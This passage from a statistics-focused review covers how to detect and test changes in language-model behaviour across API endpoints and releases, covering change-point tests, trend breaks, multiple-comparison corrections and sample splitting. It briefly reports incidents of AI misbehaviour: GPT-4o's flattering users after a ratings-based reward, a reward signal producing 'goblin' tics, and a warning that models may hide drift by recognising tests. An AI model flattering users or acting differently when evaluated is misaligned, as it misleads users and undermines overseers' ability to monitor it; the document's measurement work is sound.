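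A strict rule was necessary because the endpoints supplied a combined 42.8 years of observation, about 375,000 hours. Testing every hour at the 5% level would produce about 19,000 false alarms. If the noise were normally distributed, a threshold of 12 standard deviations would produce essentially none. But without any assumption about the shape of the noise, a value that high can occur up to once in 145 checks, or about 2,600 times in this record. The true number is probably far smaller, but the study does not estimate it. The controlled comparison does not provide an estimate either, because it measured only how well the statistic separates models.

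Chauvin and colleagues had no ground truth for the monitored endpoints, so nobody can calculate what share of the 37 detected changes were real or how many changes the rule missed. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

A large, lasting jump in the log probabilities is strong evidence that something in the service changed. The statistic can also date a large jump to within hours, because it is largest when the split between the two windows coincides with the change. However, a jump does not show that the model's behaviour changed. In one flagged case, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

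Comparisons between providers need a correction for selection too. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of observation. If every endpoint changed at the same rate, a provider observed for that long would have nine or more of the 37 changes only 0.7% of the time. Correcting for picking the highest of ten providers raises that probability to 7%. The calculation treats changes as independent, although one update can affect several endpoints. OpenAI had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of observation, which is compatible with up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

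Many providers do not return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text of the response. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then make it produce the same one every time. To find such prompts, they send many short candidates three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 new responses to each chosen prompt as a reference, so that the chance results that led to the prompt's selection do not bias the reference.

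The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in the old responses or the new ones but not in both. The theory gives exact limits on its errors, but they are weak for small samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three new responses will all be the same 25% of the time, which produces a false alarm.

For monitoring, the researchers averaged a distance between the old and new responses over up to five prompts. They counted a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. The theoretical error limits do not cover this rule, which also cannot detect a change in the first or last four days of a record.

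Over 23 days, it found changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one on 29 January 2026. This match is evidence, independent of the statistical rule, for both the change and its date. Two other changes, at other providers, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected on 23 January. That link is weaker because the researchers looked for possible explanations after finding the changes.

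*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects short responses through 800 requests and compares them with a baseline using a permutation test. It uses e-values to combine the p-values from successive checks. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and starts again from a new baseline.

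In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next hourly check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect, so the time of an alarm can be a poor guide to when a small change happened. Outside these trials, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm followed a hardware change.

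Leshin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. The successive p-values also share a baseline, so an unusual baseline would lower all of them. Multiplying the resulting e-values as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

A record without alarms does not prove stability either, partly because of the effect of reasoning settings described earlier. Kaplan also warns that drift may stay hidden because the model recognises the test.

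### Finding a break in the trend by fit

Researchers who study progress across releases expect scores to rise, so they look for a change in the rate of improvement. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record.

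Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to its capabilities index, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break between them, and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The same method dated a 40% acceleration in the METR time horizon to October 2024. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

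Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. Both scores were better with the break. But they treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch chose it by searching 5,000 dates for the best fit. The published AIC values imply a p-value of about 0.007 if Epoch had chosen the date in advance. Allowing for the search raises it to roughly 0.04, assuming evenly spaced points with independent normal noise. That assumption is doubtful for a series of record scores, so the fit alone is moderate evidence of a break.

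Epoch also resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, and the version with a break had the better AIC in 90% of the samples. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. It does not test the break against a steady trend, because samples drawn from data with an apparent bend usually contain the bend too.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models design machine-learning experiments. One metric, the compute multiplier, is how much less computing a model needs than human experts to reach the same score. The researchers searched for a break at each release date that left at least three models on each side. They then generated 3,000 series without a break and repeated the search on each. The real series had a stronger break than almost all of them, with a p-value below 0.001. This p-value accounts for the search over dates, but it assumes that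 the errors around the trend are interchangeable.

### How well the data locate the break

Evidence that a trend changed can be much stronger than evidence for when it changed. Jaffe and Sherburn found the best break at GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025. When they resampled tasks and runs, the search returned that date in 48% of samples and the date of GPT-5.4's later release in another 20%.

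Estimated dates for the 2024 acceleration vary even more. Independent analysts who fitted two lines to METR's data found earlier dates than Epoch did.

| Metric | Analysis | Estimated break | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI | 8 April 2024 | 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024 |
| METR, 50% success | Epoch AI | October 2024 | None given |
| METR, 50% success | First independent analyst | February or March 2024 | January 2023 to May 2024 in 90% of reduced data sets |
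| METR, 50% success | Second independent analyst | March 2024 | None given |
| METR, 80% success | Second independent analyst | April 2024 | None given |

The date of the break affects which explanations are possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Reasoning models could explain an acceleration that began in October, but one that began in March would have started without them. The interval for the ECI ends before o1-preview's release, but it spans 17 months and includes the releases of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is also a bootstrap interval, calculated by refitting resampled data, and its coverage isn't guaranteed in a short record, unlike that of the confidence sets described earlier.

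The scale of a metric can also shift the apparent date of a change. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

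In the data Epoch used, the longest time horizon grew from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about 30 minutes in October 2024. A steady improvement in ability would look unusually fast during this period and slower afterwards. This could shift the estimated break even if a real acceleration occurred. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

A gradual acceleration would have no single date to find. Epoch AI reports that, in simulated data, its method reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But the simulations assumed one sharp break, and Epoch notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch also did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve.

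### Predicting later releases

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, compares eight curves by how well they forecast four metrics rather than how well they fit them. The metrics are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves include a single straight line, two lines with a break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several smooth accelerations.

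For each metric, Epoch fitted every curve to the early releases and measured its errors on later ones. It then added one observation to the early group and repeated the process, including the search for a break, which used only the early data. The main measure was the error over the following six months, a period that Epoch chose in advance. Fitting chance variation in the early data gives a flexible curve no advantage on this measure, because that variation does not help to predict new releases.

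Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. For the fourth metric, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The forecasts make it much less likely that the acceleration in the three metrics came only from fitting too flexible a curve. But Epoch chose the eight curves after the 2024 acceleration was widely known, so the later data were not new to the people who designed the comparison. Good forecasts also do not establish when the change happened, since the best-performing curve has no break date. It separates models by type instead, and both types continued to appear after September 2024.

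Epoch used a leave-one-out check to see how firmly the data favour the best curve. It dropped one release at a time and ranked the curves again. For daily versions of the data, it dropped a block containing a tenth of the days each time. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so one trial is enough when there are fewer than 20 releases. On each of the three accelerating metrics, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not identify a precise growth rate.

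Epoch calls this check approximate "rather than a formal statistical test". The reduced data sets are almost identical, so they show whether the ranking depends on a particular release. Because the check does not measure how often a steady trend would produce the same ranking by chance, its 5% cut-off is not a 5% error rate.

### Which metrics share the acceleration

Finding an acceleration in three metrics is stronger evidence than finding it in one, because a quirk of one benchmark's items would not normally affect the others. But the three results are not independent, since many of the same models contribute to each. All three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training, so the results do not show that abilities that are harder to check accelerated too.

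They also don't show that the metrics changed at the same time. Epoch's separate estimates of when the ECI and METR's time horizon changed are six months apart, and both are uncertain. Testing for a shared date would require fitting the metrics together and comparing a common break with separate ones.

The WeirdML result is also limited evidence of a difference, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed an acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn's second metric, which measures the quality of a model's final result regardless of the computing used, raises the same problem. Its strongest break fell on the same date as the compute multiplier's, but with a p-value of 0.12. That does not establish that the second metric kept a steady trend while the compute multiplier's trend changed. To claim that, an analyst would have to test the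 difference between the two changes directly.

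## When a difference is noticed first and tested afterwards

Many investigations of a behaviour shift begin when a user or an employee complains that the model has become more flattering or more forgetful, and someone then searches the scores for the change. A conditional test needs a selection rule that a computer can rerun on other data, and a person noticing a change doesn't provide one.

### What a conditional test would need to know

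To calculate a selective p-value for a comparison that a person chose, the analyst would have to know whether that person would still have picked this metric and this release if the difference had been slightly smaller or if another metric had moved more.

Suppose someone notices that refusals fell by 2.4 standard errors at the newest release. In the simplest case, they would notice any difference in refusals above a certain threshold, and the selective p-value depends on that threshold.

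| Smallest difference the person would have noticed | Selective p-value |
|---|---|
| None, because the test was planned anyway | 0.016 |
| 1 standard error | 0.052 |
| 2 standard errors | 0.36 |
| 2.3 standard errors | 0.76 |

The scores are the same in every row, and hardly anyone could say afterwards which row applies to them.

Conditioning can still work when a person chooses the comparison, if that person has seen very little of the data. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani, 2016) gives analysts a plot of an algorithm's output, from which they choose the comparison to test. Because the test conditions on that output, it remains valid for any comparison chosen from the plot alone. The guarantee no longer applies if the analyst has already looked at the scores on a dashboard, because they then know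 more than the plot shows.

If the suspicion came from users' complaints about their own conversations, and the suite uses different prompts, noise in the suite's scores had no influence on the suspicion. An analyst can then apply an ordinary test to an existing metric at the release the users named, and correct only for the number of metrics tried. The selection problem returns if the analyst searches the suite for a release or metric that matches the complaint and counts only that one in the correction.

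### Picking, retuning and inventing

Picking a metric from a fixed list is the easiest choice to correct for, because the list contains every metric the analyst could have picked. In the example with 20 metrics and 12 releases, the Bonferroni threshold for all 220 comparisons is 3.69 standard errors.

Retuning the analysis after seeing the results adds unrecorded choices. Suppose the analyst could have used any of three window lengths and either of two graders, and could have kept or dropped ambiguous replies. Each comparison then has 12 versions, for a total of up to 2,640, which raises the threshold to 4.28. Versions the analyst never ran also count if the analyst would have tried them after a disappointing result. The higher threshold is tolerable, but reconstructing the full set of versions afterwards is largely guesswork.

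A metric invented to capture the complaint is even harder to correct for. Someone who starts counting a word because it seemed to appear too often could have reacted instead to another word, a tone or a formatting habit. Nobody can list everything that might have caught their attention, so no correction on the same data can account for all those possibilities.

### How documented cases were settled

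In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions. OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots, so the researchers did not have to search for a date. They took their test questions from existing data sets or wrote them for the study. The result that drew most attention, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

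No correction for selection would turn a fall of 95 points into noise. The weakness was in the metric. As the critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers, and their revised counts give these accuracies for GPT-4:

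| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The critique used harder composites, with no factor below 30, and found that the March version called almost all of them prime. Whether GPT-4 became worse at the task therefore depends partly on which composites the test includes, but its behaviour clearly changed. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the critics reproduced this by querying the same snapshots. Kaplan notes that the study also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked again, and the rates of 2.8% and 7.0% are far below the shifts in the table.

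OpenAI knew when its sycophancy problem began because it had shipped the update itself. It finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after user feedback and other early signs that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off" before the launch. The offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI could have tested every metric it had, with or without a correction for multiple comparisons, and still missed the change. It gave only an early assessment of the cause, which was that several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the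 signal that limited flattery.

Later that year, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse replies, although the model's name had not changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation. Chishti and colleagues note that routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the affected replies scored 20 points lower, the overall score would fall by about 3 points, which is easy to miss on a 500-item test.

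Anthropic determined when the problems began and ended by finding the bugs that caused them, and it credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate those bugs. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August, and another from 26 August to 5 September. A method that assumes a single change point would probably have placed the change in late August, about three weeks after the first bug began.

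A similar case followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, although its tests had shown slightly weaker results at the lower setting. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company's evaluations did not at first reproduce this decline.

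The evidence for these causes is uneven. Engineers could see in the code how the bug deleted the model's reasoning, so that finding did not depend on a significance test. Weeks of testing before release found no problem with the instruction on length. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not report how many comparisons it made or how many items the evaluation had. If the drop was three points on 500 items with a pass rate near 80%, it was about 1.2 standard errors for each model in an unpaired comparison. That was enough reason to remove one line from a prompt, but it is weak evidence that the line harmed the model.

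Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, searched logs of 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions for the date of the change and blamed updates made in February, as VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports. The first change that Anthropic confirmed came on 4 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a suspected change from February only hid the model's reasoning on screen. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so something else may have changed. Laurenzo could not tell from even a very large log which of several nearby updates was responsible. In a later reply, Cherny used Anthropic's records to rule out the lower default effort as the cause of another user's problems, because those sessions had requested high effort every time.

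Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the team saw nothing wrong in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the team's search through hardware types, software versions, prompts and features. The team found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a reply, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and slightly worse results on some older hardware. The bug has a known mechanism, but the hardware result was one of many comparisons and was reported without an error rate. The team removed the hardware anyway, and concluded that several small problems and shifts in behaviour had combined.

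OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a metric that was created after someone noticed a pattern. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. Little can be concluded from this figure alone, because some of the many thousands of words a model uses will become much more common at any release.

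Together, later findings make a much stronger case for the cause than the original rise of 175% does. Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, by which time the count was an existing metric. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as other replies. OpenAI then found that a reward signal used to train this personality favoured replies with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets it checked. Goblin mentions also became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the personality.

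### One threshold for every pair on a list

When no known cause settles the question, an analyst can still test a difference that someone noticed, provided it belongs to a declared family. This is a list of comparisons that somebody fixed without looking at the scores, such as every metric in the suite at every release boundary. Write $Z_{j,t}$ for the difference on metric $j$ at boundary $t$ in standard errors. The analyst finds a threshold $c$ for the largest of them:

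$$P\left(\max_{j,t}|Z_{j,t}|>c\right)\le0.05\quad\text{if nothing changed.}$$

The analyst can then report any pair above $c$, however they noticed it, with at most a 5% chance of any false finding. This is simultaneous inference, which gives a stated probability that all the statements in a family are correct.

The same threshold can be used to calculate a confidence interval for each difference. The earlier fall from 83% to 77% on 500 shared items had a paired standard error of 1.8 points, so its ordinary 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. With the threshold of 3.69 for 220 comparisons, the interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points. This wider interval includes zero, so the analyst can no longer rule out no change, even though the fall is 3.4 standard errors.

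Simulating the maximum can again give a lower threshold than Bonferroni. If the noise in all 20 metrics were perfectly correlated, only 11 of the 220 comparisons would be distinct, and a threshold of 2.84 would be enough. The simulation needs a good estimate of the correlations, which a dozen releases may not provide.

Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani describe a related method by Frick and colleagues for a single series. The method produces a confidence band that contains the mean at every point in the series with a stated probability. The same guarantee applies to any comparison an analyst reads off the band, even one chosen after seeing it.

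### Two metrics with p-values of 0.06

A single threshold ignores evidence spread over several metrics. Suppose two independent metrics each have a p-value of 0.06 at a known release. Bonferroni doubles the smaller one to 0.12, so the analyst reports nothing. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values instead, which gives $q=0.0036$. If neither metric changed, the probability of a product this small is

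$$q(1-\ln q)=0.0036\times(1+5.63)\approx0.024.$$

At the 5% level, the analyst can conclude that at least one of the two metrics changed, but cannot name either one. Naming the first would also require rejecting the hypothesis that it did not change, and its p-value is 0.06. The same is true of the second.

Closed testing extends this reasoning to any number of metrics. For every group of metrics, the analyst runs a 5% test of the hypothesis that no metric in the group changed. Closed testing rejects that hypothesis only if the tests for the group and for every larger group containing it all reject. The test for the group of all unchanged metrics wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. Closed testing can wrongly reject a smaller group of unchanged metrics only when that test also rejects, so the chance of any wrong rejection across all the groups is at most 5%.

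The statisticians Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari used this to bound the number of real changes in any group $S$, even one chosen after seeing the results. The minimum number is

$$d(S)=|S|-\max\{|I|:I\subseteq S,\ \text{closed testing does not reject }I\}.$$

The analyst finds the largest part of the group that might be entirely unchanged and subtracts its size from the size of the group to get the minimum number of changes in the group. With at least 95% probability, these minimums are correct for all possible groups at once.

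Suppose five independent metrics have p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60, and the analyst sees afterwards that the first three all concern refusals. Bonferroni correction rejects none of the five null hypotheses, because the smallest p-value is above the threshold of 0.01. Closed testing with Fisher's method rejects every pair among the first three, so at least two of those metrics must have changed, but it doesn't identify which ones. Even the metric with a p-value of 0.02 can't be singled out, because combining it with the metric at 0.60 gives a Fisher p-value of 0.065.

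Twenty metrics form 1,048,575 groups, but a computer does not have to test them all. Among groups of the same size, the one with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject using Fisher's method. If the method rejects that group, it also rejects every other group of that size.

Fisher's method requires independent p-values. If two metrics always had the same p-value, its 5% test would reject 9.3% of the time when nothing had changed. The two scores for sexual content in OpenAI's August table moved together so closely that combining them with it would be risky. Closed testing can instead use Bonferroni for each group, which is valid under any dependence. However, the pair with p-values of 0.06 then gives no finding.

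### Comparisons outside the declared family

The 95% guarantee for a family of 20 metrics at 11 boundaries applies to those 220 comparisons. It does not apply to a shift that the analyst finds in a metric written later, in an average over the last three releases, or in a comparison that uses only the Spanish prompts.

Choosing the family after seeing the scores also breaks the error-rate guarantee. An analyst who notices a fall in coding scores might treat the coding metrics as the family and correct only for those. If five independent families could each have been chosen this way, the chance of a false finding in at least one would be up to 23%, even though the error rate within each is 5%.

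A record of how someone noticed the difference isn't necessary if the family of comparisons clearly existed before the difference was noticed. The metrics listed in an earlier system card and the known release dates would define such a family if the developer also kept the same method of comparison.

Declaring a large family often makes a real shift only slightly harder to detect. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI could have declared a family of 50,000 dictionary words that included "goblin". At a single known release, the Bonferroni threshold for 50,000 words is 4.89 standard errors. ChatGPT produces so many replies that random variation between them would hardly matter. But word use also varies from release to release for ordinary reasons, so the standard error would have to include that variation. The family would also miss an overfamiliar tone that no single word captures.

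### Investigating an alarm before claiming a change

These corrections can hide real harms, and the risk is substantial when the shift is moderate. The table shows how often a real fall of three standard errors in one metric would pass different thresholds, and how many false leads to expect from 220 comparisons if nothing changed.

| Threshold, in standard errors | Expected false leads | Chance of detecting the fall |
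|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 11 | 85% |
| 3.00 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3.69 | 0.05 | 25% |

A developer that ignored everything below 3.69 would miss three out of four such falls. The GPT-4o case shows how harmful delay can be. OpenAI had good results, with only the impressions of a few testers against them. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

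But the threshold for investigating a problem can be lower than the threshold for announcing one. The 11 false leads expected at 1.96 are spread over 11 release boundaries, so a team with time to follow up about one per release can use that threshold, and a smaller team can use 3. Checking a false lead takes some hours of reading transcripts and logs. Reversing a change may also be easy, as it was with the single line in Claude Code's prompt, and a developer can reasonably do it on evidence too weak to support a public claim. The right investigation threshold depends on the harm and the effort of checking, not on a 5% error rate. Chishti and colleagues set the thresholds for their own release checks by intuition and treat better calibration as an open problem.

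This answer is harder to accept when investigating takes a lot of work. The Codex team assigned engineers full-time to its search, and complaints do not always lead to a cause. When users earlier felt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. There is also a risk that a result which justified an investigation will later be reported as an established change, particularly if someone has already acted on it.

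Closed testing can help direct an investigation before anyone is ready to name a metric. In the example with five metrics, the team knows that at least two of the three refusal metrics changed. It can read transcripts from all three and look for a shared cause, while publicly claiming only that at least two of them changed.

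## Testing a suspected shift on new responses

An analyst can put new questions to an old version of a language model for as long as the developer serves it. The new scores played no part in raising the suspicion of a shift, so an ordinary test on them is valid even if nobody remembers how the suspicion arose.

The analyst then corrects only for the comparisons tested on the new data. Testing four metrics at one release boundary requires a difference of 2.50 standard errors, compared with 3.69 for the full search of 20 metrics and 12 releases.

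### The procedure

1. Write down the release boundary, the metrics, the expected direction of each shift, the smallest difference that matters and the number of items.
2. Draw new items from the population that supplied the original ones, such as a reserve that the developer held back.
3. Send every new item to both versions, with the same prompts, settings and grader.
4. Test each metric once, correcting for the number of metrics carried forward.

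Specifying the smallest difference that matters determines the sample size and makes a negative result informative. Chishti and colleagues also set limits before testing an update. In their example, database code has to pass more than 95% of its tests and every JSON output has to be valid. Under a 100% limit, a model that produces valid output 99.9% of the time still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 prompts.

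New items need not match the old ones exactly. If they are slightly harder, both versions still answer the same items, so the added difficulty cannot create a false difference, though it may change the size of a real one. Collecting new responses to the old items is a weaker test. It replaces the response noise but keeps the original choice of items, so the result applies only to that item bank.

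The old version needs new scores too, because its published ones may come from a different grader or test setup. Alternating requests between the two versions helps prevent a temporary server problem from affecting only one of them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights for each model name are fixed, but that updates to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic can still change behaviour slightly.

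The analyst may be unable to match the original settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the newest version of its programming interface (API), and Claude 4.7 and later models reject non-default values even in earlier API versions. If the original scores used temperature zero, the analyst has to rerun both model versions at the default.

For the last step, Holm's method is at least as powerful as Bonferroni and controls the same error rate. It compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.30, Bonferroni confirms one metric and Holm confirms three.

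Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, to apply Holm's method to all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and these ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The tests were unpaired because only average scores were public. Paired tests might have separated more of the models.

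### How many new items

To detect a change in a pass rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with separate items for each version, the analyst needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

items per version, where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting the change) and each $z$ is a point on the standard normal distribution. For a rise from 80% to 85% at the two-sided 5% level with 80% power, this gives

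$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(0.16+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 900.$$

A Bonferroni correction for four metrics raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the number of responses needed for each metric to about 1,280. A one-sided test for a rise in a single metric would need only about 710, but could not detect a fall.

Giving both versions the same items reduces these numbers, by an amount that depends on how strongly their results are correlated across items.

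| Correlation between the two versions' results | Items for one metric | Items for each of four metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 900 | 1,280 |
| 0.3 | 630 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 650 |
| 0.7 | 270 | 390 |

Wang found that the variance usually halves, which roughly matches a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the analyst would expect the two versions to disagree on about 66 of 450 items, with 44 passed only by the new version and 22 only by the old one. Chandrahas uses the exact form of the McNemar test on these counts when the versions disagree on fewer than 25 items, and an approximation otherwise.

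The difference that first attracted attention tends to be too large, so basing the sample size on it is risky. If it were inflated by 62%, the average in Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulation, an observed rise of five points would correspond to a true rise of about three. A test with 900 unpaired items per version would detect that smaller rise only 38% of the time. The analyst should instead base the sample size on the smallest difference that matters.

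If the paired test on 450 items finds no significant shift, its confidence interval shows how large a shift is still possible. The interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. An observed rise of half a point therefore rules out a true rise of five points at the 95% level, but an observed rise of two points is compatible with both no change and a true rise of five points.

These calculations count independent items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on how models edit large files of R code, instead counted pairs of runs as independent in its original plan. It ended up with 13 runs of each of 36 tasks, or 468 pairs per model. Runs of the same task were correlated, which multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 pairs gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs. For one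 model, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so it could neither establish nor rule out an effect of the observed size, 27.6 points.

More responses per item can still help when items are scarce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* analyses a case where pass probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. Sampling four responses per item instead of one halves the variance of one model's score, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Half as many items with four responses each would therefore give the same precision as the full set with one response each, but the model would have to produce twice as many responses in total. Adding items is better if they are easy to write.

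### Splitting the items an analyst already has

An analyst with no new items can split the original items at random, search one half for a shift and test that shift on the other. Every release has to use the same split so that the comparison stays paired.

The two halves have to be independent, so paraphrases of one question, or questions about one passage, belong in the same half. Otherwise, a question that happens to suit the new version can both suggest the shift and confirm it.

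The split also has to come before anyone looks at the test half. Suppose an analyst notices a difference of 2.4 standard errors in the full suite and then tests a random half of the items. Even if nothing changed, the difference in that half will exceed 1.96 standard errors in the same direction about 36% of the time. The rate would be 2.5% in a half that had not been used to form the suspicion.

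Splitting the data also reduces power. With 900 paired items and a correlation of 0.5, a test on all of them would detect the rise from 80% to 85% about 98% of the time. A test on half of them would detect it 80% of the time if the search on the other half had found the right metric.

### Thinning a count

Sometimes the analyst has only a total, such as the number of times a model used the word "goblin" in a month. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to divide a single observation into independent parts that add up to the original. If the count has a Poisson distribution (the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate), the analyst can toss a fair coin for each event, assigning it to the search part on heads and the test part on tails. Each part is then a Poisson count with half the original mean,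 and neither carries information about the noise in the other.

*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning are special cases of the same method. The difference lies in what has to be independent. Item splitting needs independent items, whereas thinning needs the count to follow the assumed distribution. If a count has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the correlation between its two halves after coin tosses is

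$$\frac{v-m}{v+m}.$$

The correlation between the halves is zero for a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean. But one reply may mention goblins five times, which makes the total more variable. If the variance is three times the mean, the halves have a correlation of 0.5, and a chance rise in one will often appear in the other. Assigning each whole conversation to one half avoids this problem if the conversations are independent. Neufeld and colleagues also cover the negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variation, but the analyst has to know how much extra variation there is.

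An analyst can also thin a published pass rate. If a model passed 400 of 500 items, the analyst can draw 250 of the 500 results at random and count the passes, without knowing which items they came from. But when two releases answered the same items, thinning their totals separately puts some items in one release's search part and the other's test part. If the two releases' results on the same item are positively correlated, an apparent rise in the search part then makes a fall in the test part more likely. Assigning each item to the same part for both releases avoids this.

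Normally distributed scores can be divided too. The analyst halves the score, then adds random noise to one half and subtracts the same noise from the other. The resulting parts are independent only if the noise has exactly a quarter of the score's variance. Thinning therefore does not solve the problem of a short record, because the standard deviation is hard to estimate from few releases. With a dozen releases, the true standard deviation could easily be 1.5 times the assumed one, which would give the parts a correlation of 0.38.

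### Items written from failures

After a complaint, a team may collect the prompts that led to bad responses and use them as a test set. Such a set is useful for checking a fix but exaggerates the original shift.

Suppose that both versions pass each of 500 items with probability 0.8. By chance, the old version will pass and the new one fail about 80 of them. If the team keeps those 80 items and their scores, the pass rate appears to fall from 100% to zero. If the team reruns only the new version on them, it passes about 80%, which still looks like a fall of 20 points. The difference disappears only when the team reruns both versions.

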